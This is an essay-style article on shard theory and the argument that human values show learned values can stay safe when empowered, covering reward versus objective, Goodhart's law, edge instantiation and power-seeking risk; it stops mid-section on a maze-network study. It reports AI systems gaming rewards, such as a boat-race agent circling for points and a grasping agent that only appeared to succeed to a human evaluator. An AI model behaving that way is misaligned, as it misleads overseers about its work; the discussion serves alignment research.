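# Human values as an existence proof that learned values can be safely empowered

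## The fear that a learned goal will be pursued to an extreme

One of the oldest worries in AI alignment, the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems pursue what their designers intend, is that a system will learn a goal that looks good in training and then, once it is capable enough, pursue that goal in a form nobody wanted. Some researchers answer this worry by pointing to people. The most prominent are Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, who developed shard theory, an account of how reinforcement builds values. They argue that people learn much of what they care about from experience, apply those values tolerably well in new situations, and rarely wreck everything around them for the sake of one thing. If so, people would be an existence proof, an actual case showing that a mind can learn its values and stay safe once it has power.

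Critics answer that no human has ever held power on the scale at issue, and that humanity's treatment of weaker creatures counts against trusting learned values with power. The worry that a learned goal will be pursued to an extreme starts with how reward shapes a learner.

### Reward, objective and value

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, meaning anything that perceives and acts, through trial and feedback. After the agent acts, the training procedure adjusts it using a reward, a signal that depends on how good the behaviour was. Whatever led to a high reward becomes more likely in similar situations. The word "reward" comes from psychology and neuroscience, as the computing society ACM explained when it gave Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton the 2024 Turing Award for their work on reinforcement learning.

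A reward that arrives only at the end of a long task teaches little about the steps along the way. Communications of the ACM's *A Rewarding Line of Work* gives the example of a program learning chess. Winning is the only true reward, so the program learns to predict its chance of winning at each position, and a rise in that prediction after a move serves as an immediate reward. This technique is called temporal difference learning. According to the US National Science Foundation, a 1995 study connected it to the behaviour of neurons that release dopamine, and later experiments confirmed that it describes how dopamine influences learning from reward. People are therefore reinforcement learners at least in part, though these findings do not show how much of what people value comes from this kind of learning.

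Rewards are easy to confuse with objectives and with the values a learner acquires. The *objective* is what a designer intends, or what a selection process such as evolution favours. The *reward* is the signal that strengthens the thoughts and actions that came just before it. A *value* is a lasting influence that steers a mind's decisions toward some kind of outcome or conduct, and it can persist after the rewards stop.

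The reward differs from the objective whenever the reward signal leaves something out. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, collected several cases. In one, trainers wanted a system to finish a boat race and rewarded it for hitting green blocks along the course, but it learned to drive in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. In another, trainers used human feedback to teach a system to grasp an object, but it learned to move its hand so that it only looked to the human as if it had. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, attribute part of the problem to the people who supply the reward, who mix in their own beliefs about how best to reach the goal and so reward means as if they were ends.

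A system can learn the wrong value even when its reward is correct. Suppose designers want a system to reach the exit of a maze and reward it for doing so, but every maze in training has a green arrow at its exit. The system may learn to look for green arrows instead, in which case it will go to the arrow even when the arrow is somewhere else. Carlsmith also describes an experiment by Ackley and Littman, who evolved simulated creatures in a world where trees gave shelter from predators. The creatures became so strongly attracted to trees that, past reproductive age, they would starve to death rather than leave them.

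Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, took the distinction between reward and value furthest. Turner thinks a well-trained agent need not want reward, though many people infer that it will because a standard textbook defines reinforcement learning as learning to act so as to "maximize a numerical reward signal". When someone goes for pizza with friends, the taste triggers reward, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led there, such as that the friends are fun, the shop is close, and the slice is within reach. If few of those thoughts were about reward, the person mostly becomes more inclined toward pizza and company. Likewise, when a trainer presses a reward button each time a robot puts trash in a can, each press strengthens the robot's routines for handling trash, but nothing has yet strengthened a plan to get hold of the button.

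Turner limits the argument to policy-gradient methods, a family of algorithms that adjust an agent's behaviour directly. In a November 2022 correction, Turner withdrew the general claim that reward strengthens the computations preceding it, but kept the weaker claim that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. Turner also grants that some people care strongly about reward for its own sake. Still, if the main point holds, an agent that pursues its own reward signal is only one possible result of training. The fear of extremes would remain, because it requires only a learned value that differs somewhat from the objective and a mind that pursues that value hard.

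### An agent that makes people smile

Edge instantiation is the tendency of a strong optimizer to satisfy a stated goal in an extreme form that the goal's author would reject. An optimizer is a system that searches possible plans for the one that scores highest. The standard illustration comes from a serious 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard to give intelligent machines an innate love of humans. Simple machines would first learn to recognize happiness in faces, voices and body language, and engineers would then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines as their emotional values.

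In a simplified version, an agent's score is the number of smiles its recognizer detects. While the agent is weak, it can raise the score only by doing things that please people, such as telling jokes. Once it has more options, jokes become a relatively slow method. According to IEET, the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that paralysing everyone's facial muscles into a permanent smile would be more efficient. Bostrom argued that asking for smiles without direct interference with the facial muscles would fail too. Yudkowsky gives the general reason in *Edge instantiation*, which is that when one extreme plan is ruled out, the best-scoring remaining plan is likely to be extreme as well.

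Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), took this example to its extreme. If the score counts smiling faces and the agent can build anything, the best plan is to make as many faces as possible from the available matter, which requires making each one as small as possible. The result is a region of space full of molecular smiley faces with no people behind them. Yudkowsky credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the underlying observation that maximizing some features of a solution tends to push every feature the goal leaves free to an extreme value. Here the goal constrained the shape of a smile but not its size. Maximization produces such odd results systematically, whereas a vague instruction alone would produce them only occasionally.

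Hibbard objected that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, its recognizer would be more accurate than a human and would not mistake a molecule for a smile. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, replied that Hibbard was judging foolishness by how far the machine strays from what its programmers wanted. The machine has no separate copy of their wishes to check its recognizer against. At first it cannot make molecular faces, so nobody gets the chance to label one "not a smile", and once it can make them, a correction comes too late.

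Hibbard's objection has some merit, because a capable system may well understand perfectly what people mean by happiness. Carlsmith accepts this but sees the difficulty as getting the system to pursue what it understands.

Giving an agent a modest goal does not obviously stop it from pursuing that goal to an extreme. Yudkowsky imagines an agent that scores 1 if a cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise, so extra water does not raise its score. But if building copies of itself to keep refilling the cauldron would raise the probability of success from 99.9% to 99.99%, that more extreme plan has the higher expected score.

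### Goodhart's law

Economists and statisticians had encountered a milder form of the same problem. Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it, two of which require only strong selection on an imperfect measure.

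Write *V* for the true goal and *U* for the proxy, the measurable stand-in that someone optimizes in its place. In regressional Goodhart the proxy is the goal plus noise:

*U* = *V* + *X*

Choosing the option with the highest *U* favours both high *V* and high *X*, so the chosen option will usually be worse than it looks. If *V* and *X* are independent, normally distributed around zero and equally variable, the best estimate of *V* for any given *U* is exactly *U*/2. This shortfall is tolerable because a higher *U* still means a higher *V* on average.

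Extremal Goodhart occurs when a proxy that correlates with the true goal in ordinary cases stops doing so at extreme values. MIRI's *New paper* (2018) gives Garrabrant's example of height in basketball. A coach who picks taller players from an ordinary crowd will probably do better. But the tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, was 8 feet 11 inches (2.72 metres) tall because of a pituitary disorder, needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his feet. A coach who could pick the tallest person in history would choose a man who could barely have played.

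Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this happens. The proxy may be a simplification that fits well only over the range where someone fitted it, as a straight line fits a short piece of a curve. Or the world itself may work differently past some point. In their simplest model of such a change, the goal equals the measure plus a constant *x* while the measure is at or below a threshold *a*, and the measure plus a different constant *y* above it:

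*V* = *U* + *x* if *U* ≤ *a*, and *V* = *U* + *y* if *U* > *a*

Observations from below *a* can determine *x* precisely without giving any information about *y*. If *y* is far lower than *x*, an optimizer that crosses the threshold loses much of the true goal while its measured score keeps rising. The smile-maker has this problem. Smiles track happiness among living people who smile for the usual reasons, but no amount of data about those people shows what smiles are worth once something can manufacture them.

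Disaster is not mathematically inevitable. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved that the outcome depends on the tails of the discrepancy between goal and measure, meaning how common very large errors are. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimizing the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Long tails make a breakdown more likely. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith is similarly cautious about the further claim that value is fragile, so that a slightly wrong goal under extreme optimization yields almost nothing of worth. He calls the argument from extremal Goodhart less than airtight because its defenders need to say much more about when and why the correlation fails, and he thinks Russell's observation about unconstrained features falls well short of explaining this.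 The mathematics does support the worry that if a learned value contains rare but very large errors, a strong enough search will tend to find them.

### Why power makes it worse

A more capable agent considers more plans and can carry out more of them. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* states that the importance of Goodhart effects depends on the amount of power behind the optimization. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to interpolation and extrapolation. Typical outputs stay inside the range where the proxy works, but optimizing too hard leads outside it. Behaviour can change sharply there, so good results at one level of capability are weak evidence about the next. In *The Value Loading Problem*, Yudkowsky (2015) describes an AI that at first goes around making people smile, so the method used to teach it values appears to have passed its test. The same method produces the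 molecular smiley faces once the AI can build them.

Carlsmith's 2021 report identifies a difficulty with listing the bad plans in advance. Much of an advanced system's usefulness comes from finding solutions that people would not have thought of, and a designer who cannot foresee those solutions also cannot predict how they will go wrong.

Power also removes outside correction. An agent is *empowered* when it can get what it wants with few checks from other agents or from scarcity. Prices, laws, rivals and other people's refusals keep a weak agent with a slightly wrong value near the ordinary cases in which that value was harmless. An empowered agent has little besides its own values to keep it there.

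### Why people looked to humans

Human beings are general intelligences that learn at least partly from reward, and most of them do not behave like the smile-maker. They want friendship, food, status, rest, their children's happiness and many other things, and they mostly do not turn the world into any one of them. Turner notes that certain theorems about reinforcement learning, taken literally, imply that an agent would cross the world for cocaine if the drug were rewarding enough. Those theorems assume that the learner has explored every option, which real people do not do. On Turner's account, people also come to care about particular things, such as dogs, and those values give them a reason not to become someone who cares only about the next dose.

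Two of the escape routes that Yudkowsky lists seem to fit the human case. One is an agent with full coverage, whose values include everything that matters, so that no important feature of the world is left free to drift to an extreme. The other is a limited optimizer, an agent that predictably settles on unremarkable solutions. A person who declines to ruin a neighbour for profit might be an example of either. She may care about the neighbour, or she may never have had an easy and safe way to do it. Carlsmith leans toward circumstance as the reason people seem less hungry for power than the theory predicts. Most people live among others of roughly equal ability, under laws and physical limits, and most don't find founding a billion-dollar company worth the effort, though they would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. He also allows that many people treat ethical limits as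 important in themselves, so values are part of his explanation too.

Human beings are the right kind of existence proof only if their values *generalize sensibly*, which means that in situations unlike the ones that formed them, the values still favour what people cared about in ordinary cases. For example, someone who learned kindness among relatives extends it to a stranger. The smile recognizer fails this test because it counts a molecular smiley face as a smile. The people who hold the values must also be *safe* for others weaker than themselves, including those who cannot bargain, resist or retaliate. An absolute ruler whose wishes are stable and who is content with them is not safe in this sense if his subjects starve.

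If people's learned values restrain them, reinforcement has already produced minds that could be trusted with great power, and alignment researchers have a working example to study. But if the restraint comes from rivals, laws and scarcity, a decent human life resembles the smile-maker's early days, when the agent looked safe because it could not yet do anything else.

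## The argument from human beings, stated premise by premise

*Shard Theory* (Pope, Turner and colleagues, 2022), a series of twelve forum posts that began that July, starts with human beings. In the first post, Turner and Pope argue that people are a large and mostly unused source of evidence about alignment, since they are the only known general intelligences that have values. Turner, who wrote the post, credits the approach to Pope's habit of asking how humans deal with whichever part of the alignment problem looks hard.

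### Diamonds and protein computers

Their main example is an existing puzzle about how to write a program that, with unlimited computing power, would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond has a precise physical definition (a carbon atom counts if it is bonded to four other carbon atoms), so the puzzle avoids the difficulty of defining complicated human wishes. It isolates the problem of how to direct a machine's goals at something in the outside world rather than at its sensor readings or its reward.

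Researchers had approached the puzzle through AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent. Turner compares this to looking for a lost phone at an exact latitude and longitude that a friend suggests for no particular reason. Minds that care about diamonds already exist. Genes and environment together produced them, so there is a true account of how they came to care about diamonds, even if nobody knows it yet. There may be no such account for an agent that exists only in equations. The same reasoning applies to any other property that designers want and some existing mind has. For instance, some people want to help each other, so there is also a true account of how they came to want that.

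One reader objected that nobody values diamonds for their chemistry, and that people want them because clever marketing made them a scarce symbol of wealth. Turner also came to think that the precise definition was a distraction. The objection narrows the guarantee but doesn't refute it. A causal explanation must exist for the value people actually have, but one ring may satisfy that value, and there may be no such explanation for a desire to turn the universe into diamond. The argument has the same gap when applied to decency, since the decent people who exist have only ordinary human power.

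Turner then imagines an alien who says its people solved the alignment problem some time ago. They built a computer out of protein and trained it with something like deep reinforcement learning. The alien did not work on the project and has forgotten the details, but the rewards may have been crude, such as a circuit that switches on when the computer's sensors detect a certain carbohydrate. Some of the computers ended up with the listener's own values. The alien cannot promise that the method works above human intelligence or on other designs, but it leaves behind a few billion of the computers for people to study.

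The protein computers are people, and Turner thinks many alignment researchers should make it their first priority to find out how the aliens made so much progress. The story suggests that someone intended this result, but human evolution had no designer. Turner considers the difference irrelevant because the computers exist either way. That is right if the question is whether such minds are possible. The difference matters more to someone hoping to repeat the result, because an engineer who set out to make decent minds and succeeded probably has a method.

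Turner and Pope want to understand how human values form well enough to build an AI that makes diamonds, then change the training and get one that presses green buttons instead. They do not want to treat humans as a black box and reason that, since alignment "works well" for dogs and people, it may work for something slightly smarter. They acknowledge that human values may be too complicated to understand, in which case researchers might do better to study simpler artificial agents.

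### Birds and aircraft

Several readers doubted that whatever makes people decent would work at larger scales. One wrote that people get along partly because they have roughly equal power, and that they treat animals much worse. A defender of the post answered that no bird can lift a ton, but aircraft that rely on the same aerodynamic principles can lift far more. Someone who had only measured what birds can carry would have drawn the wrong conclusion about flight. On this view, nobody can say whether human kindness would scale until they know, step by step, how it forms.

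Another reader objected that AI will not have gone through the evolutionary pressures that favoured empathy. The reply was again an analogy with flight, since aeroplanes never went through natural selection either. Evolution may be why brains that learn empathy exist, but an engineer can study how such a brain works without repeating its evolution.

The analogy to flight works as a rebuttal because a mechanism may work beyond the limits of its natural examples, but it gives no positive reason to expect kindness to scale. Engineers can calculate how large and fast an aircraft must be to lift a given load, because lift grows with the area of the wing and the square of the airspeed. Nobody has a comparable law for how a person's upbringing affects what that person would do with a thousand times more power. Early aviators could also crash and try again, which may not be possible after a failure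 by an agent with that much power.

Another commenter pointed out that the history of flight is more complicated than the analogy suggests. Wilbur Wright concluded from watching birds that they roll by changing the angle of their wingtips. The brothers worked out how to do this with an artificial wing only when Wilbur idly twisted a long cardboard box in their bicycle shop. They needed only a principle from birds, and there is some dispute about how much they learned from birds at all.

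### Three claims of increasing strength

People who cite the human example draw different conclusions from it. The weakest is that humans are worth studying for alignment. Turner and Pope defend this claim in their post, and even a commenter who disagreed with their dismissal of more formal approaches accepted it. Another commenter compared the claim to saying that nuclear forces hold a wealth of untapped energy, which is true but doesn't help until someone finds a way to tap it. A third replied that physicists have tried hard to harness nuclear energy, while alignment researchers have barely looked at how human values form.

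In a June 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the alignment podcast AXRP, Pope gave two reasons for looking at human beings. The weak reason is that anyone who wants AI to match human values should know what those values are. The strong reason is that AI should, as far as possible, form its values through the same process people do. Pope compared this to copying a painting. A photograph reproduces the colours more exactly, but a second painter will also reproduce some of the texture of the brushwork, even if nobody asks for it. Since nobody can list everything that matters about human values, Pope would rather copy the process that made them. Filan pointed out that a camera gives much finer control over anything that can be measured, and Pope agreed that the comparison fails on that point.

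A stronger claim is that learning from reward can produce decent values. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) gives friendship as an example of a value that forms this way, with a friend's smile as the reward. Beren Millidge (2023), in *Computational anatomy of human values*, uses the term "existence proof" for a modest version of the claim, that human values show general agents can have "some level of alignment" to some moral code. *Shard Theory: An Overview* makes a more hopeful claim about engineering, that if the theory is right about how rewards shape values, experiments should show how to instil more of the values designers want and fewer unwanted ones.

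In the AXRP interview, Pope defended this second claim. He argued that shard theory shows alignment is not doomed from the start, because prediction and reinforcement together are the kind of training that can produce real values. But he said the theory can't guarantee that those values will be good. "Some humans are evil," Pope said, so a theory that ruled out evil would be wrong about humans.

The strongest claim is that values learned this way can be safely given great power. Turner and Pope do not assert this in their post, and their refusal to extrapolate from humans is evidence against attributing it to them. Pope does expect people to "muddle our way through" and train AI systems with values close enough to ours that the systems do not kill everyone. But this optimism also relies on the behaviour of artificial networks, which Pope considers fairly predictable outside training. At least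 one later forum writer went further and argued, partly from the human evidence, that AI would very likely be safe by default.

In an October 2024 retrospective on the personal site TurnTrout, Turner still called shard theory "broadly correct" but wished it had been called a frame instead of a theory. Turner also gave a reason for hope that comes close to the strongest claim. If an AI's decisions come from many learned influences, the mixture need not be perfect, because any strengthening of the good influences gives human welfare more weight. This depends on no other influence taking over as the system gains power, which has rarely been tested in ordinary human life.

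Turner keeps a public list of past mistakes on TurnTrout, and the argument from humans is not on it. A January 2025 entry does record slight evidence against shard theory. Turner had expected that steering vectors, patterns that researchers add to a model's internal activity to shift its behaviour, could make a model more truthful in general by strengthening its truthful "mode". On an updated version of Google's Gemini 1.5, they did no better than well-written prompts. This result concerns how language models work inside and has almost no bearing on whether people's values come from reward. The *Team Shard* page of MATS, a research mentoring programme, still invites applicants to help formalize the theory.

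### The five premises

In the 2024 retrospective Turner also regretted not having set out the claims of shard theory one by one, since arguments in that form are easier to criticize. The strongest version of the argument from humans has five premises:

1. People acquire most of their values through reinforcement during their own lifetimes.
2. Values acquired this way do not push the people who hold them to extremes.
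3. These values stay good as the people who hold them gain power.
4. Calling the values good says more than that they are ours.
5. AI systems trained by similar methods would form values in a similar way.

The conclusion is that reinforcement can give an AI system values that would stay good even if the system held great power.

Premises 2 and 3 are easy to confuse. A landlord who wants only a comfortable income is very different from a machine that fills space with smiling faces. If he would still evict a sick tenant once no court could stop him, his values satisfy premise 2 but not premise 3.

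Humans can be worth studying even if all five premises are false. If premise 1 is wrong and decency is mostly inborn, designers would learn that reward alone is not enough and that they must build something else in. Turner similarly argues that if human brains have some special feature without which they would develop quite different values, that would be important to know.

The claim that learning from reward can produce decent values depends on premises 1 and 4, and on premise 2 holding at least under ordinary conditions. Applying it to AI also requires premise 5. Only the claim about great power requires all five. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true, and they were independent, the chance that all five were true would be about 33%. If one of them is false, the claim about great power might still be true, but the human case would no longer support it.

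Premises 2 and 3 can also be read as claims about some people or about nearly everyone. If they hold for some people, the conclusion is that safe values are possible. A designer who wants to rely on the training method needs them to hold for nearly everyone it produces, but the existence of cruel people makes that claim much harder to defend.

Premise 5 is the only one directly about machines. Pope argued on AXRP that the brain learns mostly by predicting its sensory input, with a smaller amount of reinforcement on top, and that developers train language models in much the same way. Pope also cited studies in which researchers recorded brain activity while people processed text. A linear formula could predict much of that activity from the internal activity of a language model, but did far worse with an untrained model. Filan objected that Pope also thinks training data largely determine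 what a network learns, so brains and language models should turn out different because they learn from very different data. Pope partly agreed, but noted that models trained only on images and models trained only on text develop similar internal structures in some respects.

The brain recordings are weaker evidence about values than about language. A nurse and a con artist probably process the word "help" in similar ways, but they act on it differently.

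Other critics accept the resemblance but expect it to end. In the forum discussion *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, about systems that write out their reasoning, one participant called the theory "dangerously incomplete" as a model of both humans and future AI. The critic agreed that it describes current language models and usual human behaviour fairly well, but predicted that greater intelligence and more reflection would, by default, turn such a system into a maximizer of some goal or lead it to pursue reward itself. The critic offered no experiment to support this prediction. The human case cannot refute it either, because nobody has raised a person's intelligence far above the human range.

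### What one case can prove

An existence proof shows that something is possible, but trusting a training method requires evidence that it rarely fails. When one swimmer crosses the English Channel, we learn that a human can do it, but very little about the next swimmer's chances.

Suppose that each trial of a method fails with the same probability *p*, and that the trials are independent, so that the result of one does not affect another. The probability of *n* trials without a failure is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95% confident that failures are rarer than 1%, a tester needs a run of successes so long that a method with a 1% failure rate would produce it at most 5% of the time:

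0.99^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

To show with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below 1%, a tester needs 299 successes in a row. A single success, at the same level of confidence, rules out only failure rates above 95%. If one trial fails, the tester needs 473 trials in total, with no second failure. Even a 1% failure rate may be far too high for very powerful systems. If a hundred independent systems each have a 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is about 63%.

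The relevant trial is one in which a mind with learned values gains great power over others, with little to stop it from harming them. Almost none of the roughly eight billion people alive have been through that, so the size of the population does not show that there have been more than 300 trials. Someone who has never had the chance to seize a country has not shown that they would decline it. Absolute rulers come closest, but they are few, they did not come to power at random, and many of them failed the trial.

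Ordinary good behaviour is poor evidence of how people would behave without checks, because people live among others who can punish them. Suppose half of all people would behave well even if nobody could stop them, the other half behave well only because somebody could, and 99% of each group get through a given year without seriously harming anyone. A harmless year is then equally likely for a member of either group, so observing even a billion of them gives no information about which group people belong to. AI systems may not face the same checks. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, note that the social norms and institutions people live under do not constrain AI systems.

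People are also too closely related to count as independent trials of learning from reward in general. They share nearly the same genes and the same basic brain plan, and other humans raised almost all of them. Statisticians have a simple formula for how much such shared causes reduce the information in a sample. If the outcomes of any two people have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* people are worth only

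*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent cases for estimating an average. With eight billion people and a correlation of just 0.01, the result is about 100. The true correlation is unknown, but even a weak one would leave fewer than the 300 cases needed.

Pope has some evidence that the process by which humans learn values tolerates variation. Blind people have much the same morals as sighted people, although they learn from very different sensory data and evolution probably never adapted human learning to blindness. Some people have lived with only one brain hemisphere since shortly after birth, and Pope describes their behaviour as nearly identical to everyone else's. These cases suggest that decent values do not depend on one exact set of inputs or arrangement of the brain. But people in both groups still have most of the inborn reward system, grow up in human families and are kept in check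 by other people, so these cases do not test what happens when those conditions change.

Even the possibility of kindness under great power is harder to establish than it first appears. An existence proof needs only one case, but a kind person with ordinary power shows only that kindness is possible with ordinary power. Without a suitable case, the alternative is to understand the mechanism, as Turner and Pope recommend. Engineers who understand steel can calculate whether a new bridge will hold a load that no earlier bridge has carried.

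## How reinforcement could build human values

Premise 1, the claim that reinforcement builds most human values, needs a mechanism. Pope and Turner proposed one in September 2022, which they called the shard theory of human values. A *shard* is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in certain contexts. Pope and Turner use "value" broadly for such influences, including a baby's pull toward a pouch of juice.

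### Three assumptions about the brain

The theory first assumes that the cortex, the outer part of the brain that handles most perception and planning, starts out largely unstructured, much as artificial neural networks start with random connection strengths. Pope qualified this on AXRP. Genes do lay out the cortex's regions, but the layout contains little information about behaviour. Elsewhere in the brain, genes specify the circuits that keep the heart beating and probably those that pull a hand away from something painful. Infants' eyes also seem to follow faces more than other objects. But an understanding of language, for example, has to come from experience.

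The second assumption is that the cortex learns by constantly predicting sensory input and adjusting itself when a prediction is wrong. Its predictions range from what the eyes will see in the next second to whether the body will soon be ill. Over time, this produces a *world model*, an internal picture of how things work that a person can use to imagine the results of an action.

The third assumption is that hardwired reward circuits steer this learning. These circuits lie in older regions beneath the cortex and respond to simple things such as sugar on the tongue. Other things can become rewarding by association. If a trainer always makes a certain sound before giving a dog a treat, the sound eventually becomes rewarding on its own.

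If these assumptions are right, genes cannot directly specify a desire for juice pouches. Each brain builds its own concept of a juice pouch from experience, so the concept has no fixed place in the cortex where a gene could attach the desire.

### From a sip of juice to a plan

Suppose a baby waves its arms, knocks a pouch of juice against its mouth and happens to swallow some. The sugar triggers a reward. A process called *credit assignment* links the reward to the thoughts and movements that led to it, and makes them more likely in similar situations. The baby is then a little more likely to reach for the next pouch it sees.

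A standard rule from artificial reinforcement learning shows how this could work. Let *p* be the probability that the baby reaches when it sees a pouch, and let *h* be the log-odds of reaching, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). After a reach that brings a reward of size *R*, a simple policy-gradient method changes *h* as follows, where *α* sets the speed of learning:

*h* ← *h* + *αR*(1 − *p*)

If *p* starts at 10% and *αR* is 2, one rewarded reach raises *p* to about 40%, a second to 69% and a third to 81%. The brain's rule is surely messier, but the example shows why the learned behavior depends on context, since *h* describes only what the baby does when a pouch is in view. It also shows that an action the baby never tries gets no stronger, however rewarding the result would have been.

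One day the pouch is behind the baby. The baby's world model now includes that objects stay where they were, so it turns around, sees the pouch and reaches. The reward that follows strengthens turning around as well. After many such episodes the baby has a group of habits connected by the concept of juice, which Pope and Turner call a juice shard. The shard depends on the baby's beliefs about the world, so a baby who thinks the pouch is empty has little reason to reach for it.

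An older child can plan. She imagines going to the kitchen, predicts that there will be juice, and finds the plan attractive. But the kitchen is dark, and another shard, formed by past frights, makes the same plan less attractive. Pope and Turner describe this as bidding. Each shard adds to the appeal of plans of the kind that used to lead to its rewards. The winning plan often satisfies several shards at once, so the child might ask her mother to come with her.

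Some shards come to influence the person's own thinking. An adult who wants to be healthy can predict that passing a sweet shop will make her want sweets, so she takes another street. The desire for sweets then stays inactive and receives no reinforcement, while each success strengthens her concern for health. Pope also thinks people sort their own habits of thought into those they want to keep and those they don't mind losing, partly in response to what others approve of. For example, a programmer might happily take a pill that made her better at JavaScript than at Python, but she would not take one that made her a worse person.

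Shard theorists expect shards that plan ahead in this way to gain influence over those that merely react. If a few planning shards kept gaining influence, an adult could end up more single-minded than a child, which matters for premise 2.

*Shard Theory: Is It True for Humans* (2024), an essay by a recent cognitive science graduate, questions whether the planning shards reliably win, since people find it hard to keep to a diet. It also finds no obvious way for the reward system to control what enters consciousness. The bidding story seems to require something like this control, because a juice shard is supposed to bring juice to mind at useful moments. An experiment described in the same essay offers a partial answer, suggesting that past reward can at least change what catches people's attention. Participants searched for circles of particular colours, some of which earned them money. They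 became faster at finding the colours that had paid, and the effect was larger in people who released more dopamine.

A more serious objection in the essay is that people learn a great deal by imitating others and being told things. A girl may learn from a story that betraying a friend is shameful without ever betraying anyone. A defender of the theory could answer that earlier rewards taught her to care what storytellers and parents think. This is plausible, but then reinforcement would explain why she listens, and the story and the culture behind it would explain much of what she comes to value.

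### A friend's smile

Pope and Turner apply the same steps to friendship, with a friend's smile as the reward. In CHAI's summary, credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. The person becomes more inclined to seek the friend's company and do things that please her.

So far this explains why someone would want to see a friend smile, which the smile-maker wanted too. But caring about a friend also means worrying about her when she is ill in another city. According to shard theory, reinforcement strengthened thoughts about the friend herself, as the person's world model represents her, so the resulting value concerns her rather than the sight of her face. The theory does little to explain why the value should attach to her welfare in particular, or why it should last when the smiles are absent.

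Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute who shares much of this picture of the brain, thinks something more is needed. *Social drives 1* (2025) argues that because the brain never stops learning, a desire persists only while it continues to predict reward. Genes can build a circuit that reacts to the sight of a large spider, but not one that directly detects a spider hidden behind a sofa. If only visible spiders triggered an unpleasant reaction, people would soon learn to deal with spiders by closing their eyes. Similarly, someone whose only reward came from visible smiles would gradually stop caring about a friend's troubles in another city.

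Byrnes's solution is a second kind of learning that takes place before the reward. Part of the brain learns to use the person's thoughts to predict how the inborn circuits will react, and a strong enough prediction can trigger the reaction. The thought of a hidden spider then causes real alarm, and the thought of a distant friend in pain causes real distress.

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes explains why this is hard to arrange for feelings about other people. A person's knowledge of others consists of learned patterns without labels, so an inborn circuit cannot directly detect which pattern means that a friend is hurt. Byrnes proposes that inborn detectors for faces, voices and other signs of people feed a general signal that the person is thinking about someone else. This signal briefly turns attention away from the person's own bodily feelings. The inborn circuits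 then treat any feeling the cortex produces at that moment as the other person's.

Byrnes is confident about the detectors and the learned predictions, but considers the specific circuits for compassion speculative. The May 2026 version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* still has "a sketch" in its title.

Even if Byrnes is right, the mechanism does not always make people kind. If a friend's suffering is unpleasant to think about, helping her brings relief, but so does looking away or deciding that she is fine. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people ever pay attention to a suffering friend than that they look away. He suggests they do so partly because they enjoy imagining themselves as someone others would admire for their compassion. If so, some apparent concern for a friend depends on caring what others think.

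An experiment with rats shows that inborn circuits can use learned concepts. As Pope described it on AXRP, experimenters sprayed very salty water into rats' mouths, and the rats learned to avoid the sprayer. The experimenters then injected the rats with a compound that mimics severe salt deprivation. The rats went straight to the sprayer and tried to get salt water, although every earlier experience of it had been unpleasant. Pope, following Byrnes, thinks the brain had learned to connect an inborn signal for salt with the sprayer, and that another inborn circuit made the sprayer attractive once the body seemed to need salt. The story about friendship depends on a connection of this kind. But no reward in the rats' lives had taught them to want salt water, so the experiment also shows that reinforcement does not build every desire.

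### Does reward become the goal?

The rule for the baby's reaching fits Turner's view that a learner need not want reward, because *R* only affects the size of a change. Pope compares reward to a chisel that shapes values. Turner calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward. A person who would choose the sensation of having raised happy children over actually raising them would be a reward optimizer.

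Most people don't want to stimulate their reward centres directly, even if they know that doing so might feel better than anything else. *Shard Theory: Is It True for Humans* recounts that, by contrast, rats with electrodes in certain parts of the brain pressed a lever to stimulate themselves until they were exhausted, and ignored food even when they were starving. Turner's explanation is that people come to value friends and interests long before they learn that the brain has a reward system, and that these values give them a reason to refuse the electrode, as they do with addictive drugs.

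This evidence is weaker than it first appears. People may avoid brain surgery because it is frightening, dangerous and hard to obtain. Some critics define self-stimulation to include methods that don't require surgery, and by that definition people do a good deal of it. Turner suspects that most people, unless they were very hungry, would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over pizza without the pleasure. Turner distinguishes pleasure from reward, but takes this as a sign that people care about their own experiences to some extent. The human case therefore supports the modest claim that reward need not become a mind's main goal.

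In a comment on the same essay, a reader with a 23-year career in computational cognitive neuroscience argued that Turner's claim holds for simple learners but not for humans, because people can form theories about what drives their rewards. A mind that does this well might work out what reward is and then adopt it as its goal.

The philosophical question is still open. According to de Font Reaulx's 2026 slides, theorists require reward to be simple enough for inborn signals to provide, and also to be what an agent ultimately tries to achieve. Turner drops the second requirement. Premise 1 depends only on the first, because reinforcement could build people's values even if some people also came to value reward.

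### A network trained to find cheese

Turner wanted evidence that real trained systems develop several influences tied to different situations. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), a study he supervised, examines a small network that finds its way through mazes. An earlier group had trained the network, which has 3.5 million adjustable connection strengths, on 100,000 randomly generated mazes. In each maze, a piece of cheese lay somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares in the top-right corner, and the network received a reward for reaching it.

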